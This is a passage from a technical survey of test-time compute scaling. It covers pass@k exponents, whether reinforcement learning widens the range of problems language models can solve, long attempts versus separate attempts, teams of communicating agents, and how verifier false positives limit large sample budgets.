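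If training only multiplied every small p by the same factor, b would stay the same and the curve would shift towards smaller budgets, as the sampling view expects. The exponents that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted for the Pythia models on MATH suggest that more happens than this:

| Model | b | Increase in attempts that halves the unsolved share |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.194 | 36 times |
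| Pythia-410M | 0.286 | 11 times |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.336 | 7.9 times |
| Pythia-12B | 0.370 | 6.5 times |

The last column follows from b and applies once a model has solved most of the problems. The smallest model had not done this even after 10,000 attempts. The larger models, which took more computation to train, gained more from each increase in attempts. This fits the view that training makes extra inference more useful, although all of these models are weak by today's standards.

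Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, offers a mathematical model of why this might happen. A fixed network turns each example into a list of numbers, and training adjusts only a final layer that predicts a single number from that list. The correct answer varies randomly around an average, and the hard examples are those on which it varies much more than on others. Training uses N examples, each with one randomly drawn answer.

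At test time, the trained model makes one prediction for a new example, and k fresh correct answers are drawn at random. The model succeeds if at least one of them is close enough to its prediction. Usually, the model's attempts vary and the correct answer is fixed, but Levi shows that the exponent is the same either way.

Two kinds of example then have a small p. On some, the correct answer varies so widely that few draws land near any prediction. These produce an exponent β, which belongs to the task. On others, the answer varies little but the model's prediction is wrong, so the draws cluster around a value that the model has missed. These produce a second exponent, γ(N), which grows as training reduces the model's error. The unsolved share is approximately

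P k^(−β) + P_N k^(−γ(N)),

where P and P_N do not depend on k. When k is large, the term with the smaller exponent dominates, so the curve falls with exponent min{β, γ(N)}.

Since γ(N) is roughly inversely proportional to the model's average squared error, halving that error doubles it. Suppose that β = 0.5 and γ starts at 0.125:

| Squared error relative to the start | γ(N) | Exponent of the curve | Increase in attempts that halves the unsolved share |
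|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 256 times |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 16 times |
| 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 times |
| 1/8 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 times |

The first two times the error is halved, extra attempts become far more effective, but the third halving leaves the exponent unchanged. The examples that are still hard by then are hard because their correct answer varies, which training cannot change. Further training can still lower the curve, but it no longer steepens it.

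Levi derives a rule for dividing a fixed budget between training examples and attempts. While the exponent is still rising, more of the budget should go to training than a calculation with a fixed exponent would suggest, because training also makes every later attempt more useful. Once the exponent is close to β, attempts should take priority. A laboratory could apply the rule by measuring the slope at successive stages of training to see when it stops rising.

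In two small experiments, the exponent rose with more training data and then levelled off, as predicted. In one, Levi trained a final layer to classify images on which human labellers disagreed to varying degrees. In the other, a small language model learned from a larger model's solutions to between 10 and 6,309 GSM8K problems.

Applying the rule to research mathematics would be a large extrapolation. Levi's model has the limit β because the correct answer varies at random, but the truth of a mathematical statement is fixed, so it isn't clear what would impose the same limit on a model that writes proofs. Levi's model also gives every example some chance of success, so it can't be used to tell whether a problem is impossible. Levi adds that a stronger language model may make a complex task simpler, which would raise β. The curve could then become steeper again with each new generation of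 models, so a slope that had stopped rising for one generation would be a poor reason to stop investing in training.

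## Whether reinforcement learning makes new problems solvable

Comparisons between successive models reflect every kind of training, but there is a narrower dispute about the effect of reinforcement learning alone. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for correct answers, might let it solve problems that the base model (the model before this training) would miss even with hundreds of attempts. Or it might only help the model solve, in fewer attempts, problems that the base model could already solve. Developers of open models often release both versions, so outsiders can compare them using the same number of attempts.

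### How pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls

In a typical run, the model makes about eight attempts at each training problem. The algorithm rewards the correct ones by changing parameters that the model uses for every problem, so a habit that helps with most of the training problems spreads to the rest.

Suppose problem A can be solved with ordinary algebra and problem B only with a rare geometric construction, and nine in ten training problems resemble A. Before training, the model tries the algebra in 10% of its attempts on either problem and the construction in 1%. After training, it tries the algebra in 95% and the construction in 0.1%.

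| | Success per attempt, before | Success per attempt, after | Solved within 256 attempts, before | Solved within 256 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 10% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Problem B | 1% | 0.1% | 92% | 23% |
| Average | 5.5% | 48% | 96% | 61% |

The trained model has the higher average with up to 18 attempts per problem, and the base model has the higher average from 19 onwards. If the success rate on problem B had stayed at 1%, average pass@256 would have stayed at 96%. Either way, training has made a solution that the base model already found more likely, without making any new problem solvable within 256 attempts. Training would do that if it raised the success rate on a third problem from one in a million attempts to one in a hundred, because the chance of solving it within 256 attempts would rise from 0.03% to 92%.

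The model has little opportunity to learn about problem B because a group of eight attempts contains no success 92% of the time. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, scores each attempt against the average of its group, so a group of eight failures produces no correction. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies the central obstacle as the lack of successes to reward on the problems that most need new ideas.

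### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement-trained versions of each, on mathematics benchmarks ranging from school word problems to AIME 2024, a US competition. Each model made between 128 and 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On MinervaMath, which includes many physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts. Programming tasks and mathematics problems with pictures gave similar curves.

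In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues themselves trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems, saving copies of the model during training. The table shows the model's scores on 821 similar problems held out from training and on 500 problems from MATH.

| Training steps | Held-back problems, pass@1 | Held-back problems, pass@256 | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
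| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Pass@1 on the held-out problems almost tripled, while pass@256 fell by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems, mostly late in the run. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms at pass@256, three finished very slightly above the base model on these problems, and all six finished very slightly above it on MATH. There is therefore stronger evidence that training produced no large gain at pass@256 than that it caused a loss.

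Comparing which problems each model solved supports the same conclusion. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming tasks, the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger one, did raise the whole curve. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model solved substantially more problems than its base model at every number of attempts that Yue and colleagues tested. Small models can therefore learn to solve more problems from examples, but they seem to have difficulty discovering the solutions unaided.

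### Correct answers from wrong reasoning

A base model may sometimes reach the right answer by accident, and more attempts make this more likely. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time.

For this reason, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a reinforcement-trained version, and had another AI model check each solution several times. The base model caught up as before when only answers counted, but when reasoning counted too, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Its lead was especially clear on the 2025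 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on MinervaMath.

The checker had only 8 billion parameters, and its mistakes could bias the comparison in either direction. If it accepted flawed arguments, it probably helped the base model, which produces more of them, so the true gap would be larger. It may also have rejected valid arguments because the base model wrote them untidily, in which case the true gap would be smaller.

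Yue and colleagues had also read some solutions by hand. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest word problems it solved, and the trained model had one for 23 of its 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the counts were five of six and four of six. These samples are tiny, but the programming results support them, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Accidentally correct answers probably explain part of the base models' advantage in competition mathematics, and much less of it elsewhere.

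### ProRL and longer training

Another reply is that the early experiments were too short and too narrow. ProRL, a 2025 paper from Nvidia and its collaborators, suggests that other groups trained on one subject and stopped before their models could explore. It reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for much longer with the ProRL method could solve new kinds of problem.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), including four of ProRL's authors, tested that claim in *The Invisible Leash* with thousands of attempts per question. Of 3,404 questions, the base model and the second version of ProRL both solved 2,388. ProRL alone solved 48, and the base model alone solved 175. Chance affects these counts, because a question with a very low success rate may be solved by one model and not the other. But if both models had the same success rate on a question, it would be equally likely to be solved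 by ProRL alone or by the base model alone, so chance alone can't explain a difference of more than three to one.

The averages combine tasks with very different results. On a hard version of graph colouring, a puzzle about assigning colours to connected points, the base model succeeded in 12% of single attempts and ProRL in 96%, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the base model 40%. On three other puzzles, including another version of graph colouring, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. These three cases are more convincing because Wu and colleagues had rewritten the instructions and the grading so that the base model would not fail merely for formatting an answer incorrectly.

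Even the first graph-colouring result would matter to someone with an open problem. If the base model needs 2,048 attempts to find a solution, at $300 each, the total cost is $614,400, which only a very rich buyer could afford. The trained model would probably find the same solution in one attempt, for $300.

### Training on the problems a model fails

If ordinary training neglects hard problems, developers can change what it rewards. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, start from the slope of the pass@k formula. A small increase in p raises a problem's pass@k by

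k(1 − p)^(k−1)

times that increase. For k = 256, this factor is about 198 when p = 0.001 and practically zero when p = 1/8. A model that succeeds once in eight attempts will therefore already solve the problem within 256, and further training on it can only make the model's habits narrower. In their run with a 7-billion-parameter model, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

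They then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. The algorithm had no success to reward, but it could make the observed mistakes less likely, which leaves more probability for everything else. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Their final method gives each problem a weight according to how much progress on it would raise pass@k:

| Benchmark | Base model, pass@1 | Weighted training, pass@1 | Base model, pass@256 | Ordinary training, pass@256 | Weighted training, pass@256 |
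|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 75.6% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 24.4% | 37.1% | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

Weighted training avoided the losses, but it made few new problems solvable. It added three of the 30 problems on AIME 2025, and results on the other three benchmarks barely changed.

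Chen, Zheng and colleagues also followed problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but more problems became unsolvable over the same period. This is evidence that a model can learn to solve new problems even while its average falls. However, 256 failures are consistent with a success rate of about 1.2%, so the base model might have solved some of the same problems in a second round of attempts.

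### Why theory predicts a limit

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, treats a model as a mixture of strategies that it applies to all problems. Let w_j be the share of attempts that use strategy j, and f_j the average success rate of that strategy over the training problems. In an idealised version of the training, the new share is

w_j × e^(τ f_j) / (sum of the same expression over all strategies),

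where τ measures how long training has lasted. The example of problems A and B follows this rule. Algebra starts with a share of 0.10 and solves 90% of the training problems, the construction starts with 0.01 and solves 10%, and the remaining 0.89 of attempts solve nothing. With τ = 5.7, the three expressions are 16.9, 0.018 and 0.89. Dividing the first two by the total gives 95% for algebra and 0.1% for the construction.

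The shares must add up to 1, so one strategy's share can grow only if another's shrinks. Liu proves that if every strategy is the only way to solve some problem, any update that raises pass@1 must make at least one problem harder for the model. If the losses fall on the hardest problems, the base model will overtake the trained one at large k. If one strategy is at least as good as all the others on every problem, training can favour it without making any problem harder.

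Liu concludes that reinforcement learning cannot widen the range of solvable problems, but this follows partly from the assumptions. The list of strategies is fixed, so the model can never invent a new one. Within that list, long enough training could turn a strategy used in one of a million attempts into a common one, provided it worked on many problems. The model could then solve more problems at any budget a laboratory could afford. Under Liu's strictest assumptions, preventing every loss would also eliminate the whole gain in pass@1. The weighted training kept most of that gain with no average loss up to 256 attempts, which suggests that real strategies overlap more than those assumptions allow.

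A rare strategy has to appear in the model's attempts before training can reward it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that, without exploration from outside, training mainly changes the probabilities of attempts that the model already produces. The wait for such a strategy can be very long if a solution needs many correct choices in a row and the reward comes only at the end. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, the number of rewards a learner needs may grow exponentially with the length of the answer.

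### MATH-Beyond

Many of these comparisons use benchmarks that the base model eventually solves almost completely, which leaves little room for new successes. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built *MATH-Beyond*, a benchmark of problems that open models fail. From 53,682 problems, they kept those with whole-number answers and self-contained wording. They discarded any that a 7-billion-parameter distilled model solved within 16 attempts, and took a random sample of the rest. To exclude faulty answers, they required one of two stronger OpenAI models to reproduce the answer on file. After they removed duplicates of existing benchmarks, 184 problems remained.

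Twenty-one models with up to 8 billion parameters then made 1,024 attempts at each problem. Of these problems, 181 went unsolved by at least one model, and 41 went unsolved by all 11 base models. The 41 are not exceptionally hard for people, since GPT-5 rated none of them above 6.5 on a ten-point scale of human difficulty.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues report how many of a base model's failures its trained version solved with 1,024 attempts. Their totals for each model also reveal how many problems it lost:

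| Trained model | Method | Base model failed | Newly solved | Solved by the base model but lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 1 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 9 (8%) | 31 |
| ProRL, version 2 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 11 (10%) | 38 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 6 (5%) | 33 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21 (21%) | 25 |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 66 (59%) | 21 |
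| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 77 (66%) | 13 |

All four reinforcement-trained models lost more problems than they gained. Even the small gains may overstate the effect of training, because the benchmark counts a problem as beyond the base model after 1,024 failed attempts. If the unsolved share fell as a power of the number of attempts, with an exponent of only 0.1, another 1,024 attempts by the same base model would solve about 7% of those problems. Skywork's 21% is harder to explain this way. Its developers used a higher temperature and adjusted the training to keep the attempts varied, which may have helped it explore.

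On average across the 21 models, each additional 64 attempts solved fewer new problems than the last, and the share of newly solved problems for the reinforcement-trained models had largely levelled off by 1,024 attempts. The shrinking gains are weak evidence of a ceiling, because they would appear even if every doubling of attempts added the same number of problems. In that case, going from 960 attempts to 1,024 would add less than a tenth as many as going from 64 to 128. The levelling off is stronger evidence, though it is based on between 6 and 21 problems per model.

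### Pretraining and reach

The same data are stronger evidence that pretraining makes new problems solvable. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 36 of the 181 problems within 1,024 attempts, and the 7-billion-parameter version solved 61. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had further training on mathematical text, solved 66, and its 7-billion-parameter version solved 80. OLMo-7B solved 23, and its successor OLMo-2-7B solved 49. These models had no reinforcement learning aimed at such problems, and each pair had the same number of attempts, so the differences are unlikely to come only from concentrating probability on solutions the models could already reach.

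Larger models do not always do better, since Qwen3-8B-Base solved slightly fewer problems than Qwen3-4B-Base. Some of the text used in later training may also have included these problems or similar ones. But the pattern agrees with the early Codex experiment, in which models not trained on code solved almost nothing even with a hundred attempts. Pretraining can add facts and methods the model lacked, while reinforcement learning can only learn from what the model's own attempts produce.

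### From small models to frontier systems

Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and short training runs on school or competition mathematics. Frontier laboratories use far more reinforcement learning, on more varied tasks, with tools and much longer attempts. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a controlled study, found gains at pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement on the task and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Pretraining often leaves too little room for improvement on school mathematics because it covers the subject so thoroughly.

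A rich laboratory can also afford many attempts at each training problem. With 5,000 attempts, a model with a success rate of 0.001 will almost certainly succeed at least once, and the laboratory can train on that success. If this training raises the success rate on related but harder problems a thousandfold, some that started at one in a million become trainable in the next round. Repeating the process could greatly extend the model's reach. Nobody has published a test of this at frontier scale. Reach has grown between frontier generations, but pretraining may have changed as well, so the gains can't be confidently attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

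The small-model results are therefore weak evidence of a permanent ceiling on reinforcement learning, but much better evidence that a model with a higher pass@1 does not necessarily solve more problems when given many attempts. This matters to a laboratory choosing a model for a large sample budget. In the run by Yue and colleagues, the checkpoint from step 450 did best on the held-out problems with a single attempt. With 256 attempts, the checkpoint from step 150 solved 4.4 percentage points more of them than the one from step 450, and the base model solved more still.

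## Separate attempts, longer attempts and teams of agents

Most of the limits described so far, such as the ceiling Epoch AI projected for GPT-5 on FrontierMath, come from separate attempts, in which each run starts from scratch without any results from the others. A laboratory could instead use the same sample budget for one long attempt, or for a team of agents that share what they find. Whether this solves more problems depends largely on whether later work can build on partial progress.

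### Ten steps, each found one time in ten

Suppose a proof needs ten steps, and a model finds each step in one try out of ten. A blind attempt has to get all ten right before anyone checks it, so it succeeds with probability 0.1^10, and the model needs about 10^10 attempts on average. If a verifier checks each step and the model keeps the correct ones, it needs about ten tries per step, or a hundred in all. At a dollar a try, the cost falls from $10 billion to $100. For m steps, each found with probability q, the expected numbers are

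(1/q)^m blind attempts, or m/q tries at single steps.

The saving requires a verifier that can identify a good step before the rest of the proof is written. Lean can confirm that a lemma is true, but not that it will help to prove the theorem. Keeping progress also doesn't make the hardest step any easier. If the model has a one in ten chance of completing each of nine steps and a one in a million chance of completing the tenth, it still needs about a million tries, and better training may be the only practical way to reduce that number.

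Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, checked every step of a real task, the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves disks between three pegs, and 20 disks take about a million moves. Their system asked a model for each move repeatedly until one answer led by k votes. If the correct move has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

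p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With p = 0.99 and a lead of four votes, voting produces a wrong move about once in 100 million moves, so the whole task succeeds about 99% of the time. Without voting, the model would probably make a mistake within a few hundred moves. The system completed the puzzle without an error, but Meyerson and colleagues had defined the steps in advance, and each one was easy. An idea that appears in one try out of ten would often lose such a vote.

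### Eleven attempts at one Tier 4 problem

In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki compares eleven independent attempts by a language model at a FrontierMath Tier 4 problem he wrote. NDTV identified the model as GPT-5.4. One attempt gave the correct answer. The table shows how many of the ten failed attempts found each of the seven steps in the official solution.

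| Step | Fully found | Partly found | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify a simpler structure | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2. Compute a key invariant | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 3. Recognise that the objects form a special class | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 4. Derive auxiliary objects | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 5. Express the count through those objects | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 6. Work out which cases meet the constraints | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 7. Use symmetry to simplify the total | 0 | 1 | 9 |

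Together, the failed attempts contained four of the seven steps in full and part of each of the other three. A team that pooled them would have had most of the solution, but would still have had to complete steps 3, 5 and 7 and work out which fragments to trust. The attempts offered little help with that, since even the successful attempt's answer was labelled a best guess. Three of the failed attempts produced guesses that were 6.4% to 6.8% too high, so more attempts of that kind would probably have repeated the mistake.

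The table also suggests that the ten-step example understates the chance that a blind attempt succeeds. If the seven steps were independent, multiplying the shares of the eleven attempts that fully found each step would give a success chance of about one in 93,000, but the actual rate was one in eleven. The attempt that fully recognised the special class also found everything else, which suggests that this one insight made the later steps much easier.

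This is a single problem, and the grading is rough. Naskręcki produced the analysis with an AI coding tool, and its total score for each failed attempt is half a point to a point lower than the step grades imply.

### When to continue and when to restart

The simplest way to keep partial progress is to let one attempt run longer. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that this becomes necessary once separate attempts have solved the easy problems.

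Hasan and colleagues, whose forecasts for olympiad problems separated finding a strategy from carrying it out, used the same distinction to compare long and short attempts. They divided each attempt into blocks of 200,000 tokens. Let α be the chance that a model without a workable strategy finds one in the next block, and let ε(j) be the chance that it turns the strategy into a proof within j blocks, counting the block in which it found it. An attempt of K blocks then succeeds with probability

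s(K) = Σ α(1 − α)^(k−1) ε(K − k + 1), summed over k from 1 to K.

Each term covers the case where the model finds the strategy in block k and has the remaining blocks to finish the proof. The next table applies the formula to three invented models with eight blocks each.

| Chance of finding a strategy per block | Strategies proved within one, two and three or more blocks | One attempt of eight blocks | Eight attempts of one block |
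|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 1% | 20%, 60%, 100% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 20%, 20%, 20% | 20% | 57% |

If the model finishes every proof quickly, how the budget is divided makes no difference. If it rarely finds strategies and needs time to carry them out, which seems likely on open problems, one long attempt is much better. Hasan and colleagues prove that this holds whenever strategies are rare enough and extra time improves execution. If the model finds strategies easily but cannot finish most of them however long the attempt, it should start again.

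The formula assumes that a model is as likely to find a new strategy late in an attempt as at the start. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) found that this assumption can be wrong. On competition mathematics and programming, several older models did better with independent answers than with the same number of successive revisions. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the prompt did no harm, so the length of the text was not the main problem. Models that could see their earlier answers reasoned less and produced more similar solutions. In one example, a model gave the wrong answer 147 twice in a row with almost the same argument.

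This seems to be less of a problem for newer models. The UK AI Security Institute found that three recent ones did better on FrontierMath with one long attempt than with ten short ones. Hasan and colleagues found large differences even between recent models. At seven points during an attempt, they compared continuing for one more block with starting again. The table shows how many solutions out of 171 trials each policy lost on average, compared with making the better choice for every problem.

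| Model | Always continue | Always restart | Follow the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9.74 | 0.57 | 1.57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.14 | 3.62 | 2.29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.10 | 1.19 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.24 | 3.14 | 1.38 |

Restarting is almost always better for Muse Spark than continuing an attempt. For the other three models, the choice affects only one to three solutions, so a good rule for when to stop an attempt is useful but will not make many new problems solvable.

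A short hint helped stuck models far more than extra time alone. Hasan and colleagues took 176 attempts at olympiad problems from 2026 that had no valid proof after 600,000 tokens and continued each for another 200,000. Fifteen then succeeded. When the models also received a correct sketch of at most 25 words, 77 succeeded. In a separate test, sketches taken from other problems did not help, so the improvement came from the content of the hint. Most of these attempts therefore lacked an idea or the ability to use one, and more time alone rarely supplied either. Another agent that had found the idea could have helped many of them succeed by sharing it.

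### Teams that share discoveries

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can help one another in this way. Identical agents received the same task and a shared log, with no leader or fixed roles. Each agent had to start with a different approach, publish its measured results, and adopt another agent's approach only if it was clearly better.

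The first test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, in which a player must work out the rules of an unfamiliar game while playing it. Each game has six to ten levels.

| Agents | Games solved by independent agents | Games solved by a team | Independent agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

A team of agents therefore matched more than four times as many independent agents. The teams also used more tokens per agent, so the token savings were smaller, at 3.8 times for teams of three and 4.9 times for teams of five. These averages are based on very few successes, because teams of five solved only four of the 25 games even once.

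One of those four, LP85, is the best evidence that communication can help agents solve problems they couldn't solve separately. Single agents failed all 64 attempts at it, while teams of five solved it in 65% of theirs. Sixty-four failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 4.6%, but five independent agents with that rate would succeed only about 21% of the time. It would take at least 23 independent agents to match the team. A single agent with five times the usual number of moves also did much worse than the team.

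Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a model like the ten-step example. A task has m stages, and agent i needs time X_ij for stage j. Independent agents finish when the fastest of them has completed every stage alone, whereas a team moves on as soon as any member completes the current stage:

independent agents: the minimum over i of (X_i1 + … + X_im)

team: the sum over j of the minimum over i of X_ij.

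Suppose a problem has ten stages, each taking an agent an hour on average, with exponentially distributed times. The chance that at least one of five independent agents finishes within five hours is about 15%, while a team of five almost always finishes in that time. The team result assumes that agents can share progress without losing time and keep searching in different directions.

Two research tasks came closer to these conditions than most. In the first, agents wrote programs to pack polyominoes, shapes made of joined squares, into the smallest possible rectangle. The best of 20 three-agent Sonnet teams scored 0.945 within three hours, while the best of 60 single agents, with the same total working time, scored 0.883. The previous record was 0.894. In the winning team, one agent proposed placing each piece where it touched the most occupied squares, but its program was slow and barely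 improved the score. A second agent rebuilt the method from the first agent's message and made it fast enough to be useful, and a third extended it to the walls of the rectangle.

The second task was to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. Over 96 hours, a team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents reached 1,957 bytes, beating the best known human solution of 2,461 bytes. The best of four independent agents reached 3,160 bytes. With so few runs, the size of the team's lead over the independent agents is uncertain.

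### When independent agents do better

Communication takes time, so it can hurt a team's performance when the budget is small. In ARC-AGI-3, independent agents did better than communicating agents until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens. When Park and colleagues cut each team member's moves to a fifth, the team did worse on LP85 than a single agent with the same total number of moves.

Teams also need a way to measure progress before the end. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the official tests run only after the agents finish. One agent solved 52.5% of the tasks, two independent agents solved 62.4% between them, and a team of two solved 60.7%. The gap between the last two is less than two of the 89 tasks. The comparison also favours the independent agents, because the benchmark counts a task as solved if either succeeded, while a user would have to choose between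 their answers.

Running several agents helps much less if they copy one another. If all five agents in the ten-stage example followed the same path, they would finish within five hours only 3% of the time, compared with 15% for independent agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes how readily identical agents make the same choices. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a shared project the same name. *PaCoRe* (2026) reports the opposite failure, in which models often ignore useful findings from parallel attempts and start the problem again.

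Some of a team's apparent advantage may come from searching in more places. Anthropic had 45 coordinating agents look for security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. But the independent agents had instructions to search only the core code, and within that code the two methods used similar numbers of tokens per flaw. No one has published a comparison between the largest efforts, such as OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations with roughly 10,000 agents, and the same number of independent agents, so we can't tell how much communication contributed.

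### One budget for many problems

When a solution to any of several hundred problems would be welcome, choosing which one to attempt next can also save money. *More Bang for the Buck* proposes a method called Reset-and-Discard. The model attempts every problem once, drops the ones it has solved, and repeats this with the rest.

The method works because a failure is evidence that a problem is hard. Suppose half the problems have a 50% chance of being solved on each attempt and the other half have a 0.1% chance. An attempt at a random new problem succeeds about 25% of the time. After one failure, the problem is twice as likely to be hard as easy, and another attempt at it succeeds only about 17% of the time. The paper proves that, when attempts are independent and nobody knows the difficulties in advance, no other order of attempts solves more problems on average for the same budget.

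On SWE-bench Lite, the set of real software faults, Reset-and-Discard needed 17 to 36 times fewer attempts than working on each problem until it was solved. That is a weak baseline because it can use the entire budget on one impossible problem, and a sensible user would give up sooner. With a large enough budget, both policies solve the same problems. Reset-and-Discard also doesn't reduce the number of attempts needed to prove one particular theorem.

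### Extending reach or saving money

Reset-and-Discard and rules for restarting mainly save money. Longer attempts and teams can do more because they preserve progress that would be lost between separate attempts. If that cuts the cost of a solution from billions of dollars to hundreds, the problem becomes solvable in practice. The evidence for this benefit is good where agents can measure their progress, as in games, packing and compression. Many open conjectures have no such measure, and a partial proof may turn out to be worthless.

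Even successful teams may achieve less than a better model. Five communicating Sonnet agents solved 8% of the games in ARC-AGI-3, but Park and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on it.

A stronger model can also cost less than several attempts by a cheap one. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted the cost of every call, including those used to choose between answers. On 60 competition mathematics problems, the cheap model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 77% with one answer and 87% when it wrote three and picked one, at about 18 cents per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95% with one answer, at about 10 cents. On programming problems, though, a single answer from Flash scored higher than Opus and cost half as much. It is therefore worth comparing the available models on similar problems before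 paying for more attempts or a team.

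## Checking answers in mathematics and the sciences

Anyone who generates a million attempts at an open problem also has to find the correct one among them. Benchmarks avoid this difficulty because the answers are already known. Outside benchmarks, most verifiers make mistakes, which limits what a large sample budget can achieve.

### False positives among a million attempts

Let p again be the chance that an attempt is correct, and let f be the false-positive rate, the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong attempt. Suppose that it always accepts correct ones. An attempt is then correct and accepted with probability p, and wrong but accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The share of accepted attempts that are correct is

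p / (p + (1 − p)f), or about p / (p + f) when p is small.

The table shows a million attempts at a problem with p = 10^(−4).

| False-positive rate f | Correct attempts accepted | Wrong attempts accepted | Share of accepted attempts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^(−2) | 100 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| 10^(−4) | 100 | about 100 | 50% |
| 10^(−6) | 100 | about 1 | 99% |

Even if a verifier rejects 99% of wrong attempts, about 99 of every 100 attempts it accepts here are therefore wrong. Making ten million attempts would not change that share, because it would produce ten times as many accepted attempts of both kinds, correct and wrong. The share depends only on how f compares with p, so a harder problem, which has a lower p, needs a verifier with a lower f.

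If the model cannot solve the problem at all, every attempt the checker accepts is wrong. Even if the checker accepts a wrong answer only once in a million times (f = 10^(−6)), a million attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success, and a larger sample budget raises that chance.

Several verifiers can do better than one if they make different mistakes. Three independent checks, each with f = 10^(−2), together accept only one wrong attempt in a million. But if one wrong attempt in a thousand contains an error that all three miss, the combined f cannot fall below 10^(−3), and only about 9% of accepted attempts at this problem would be correct.

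### Programs that pass incomplete tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) gave the first full account of this limit for language models in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, first circulated as *Inference Scaling fLaws*. They accepted a program if it passed the original tests for a short programming task, then checked its correctness with a much larger set of hidden tests. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. An accepted program turned decimals into whole numbers, a fault the original tests missed because they contained only whole numbers.

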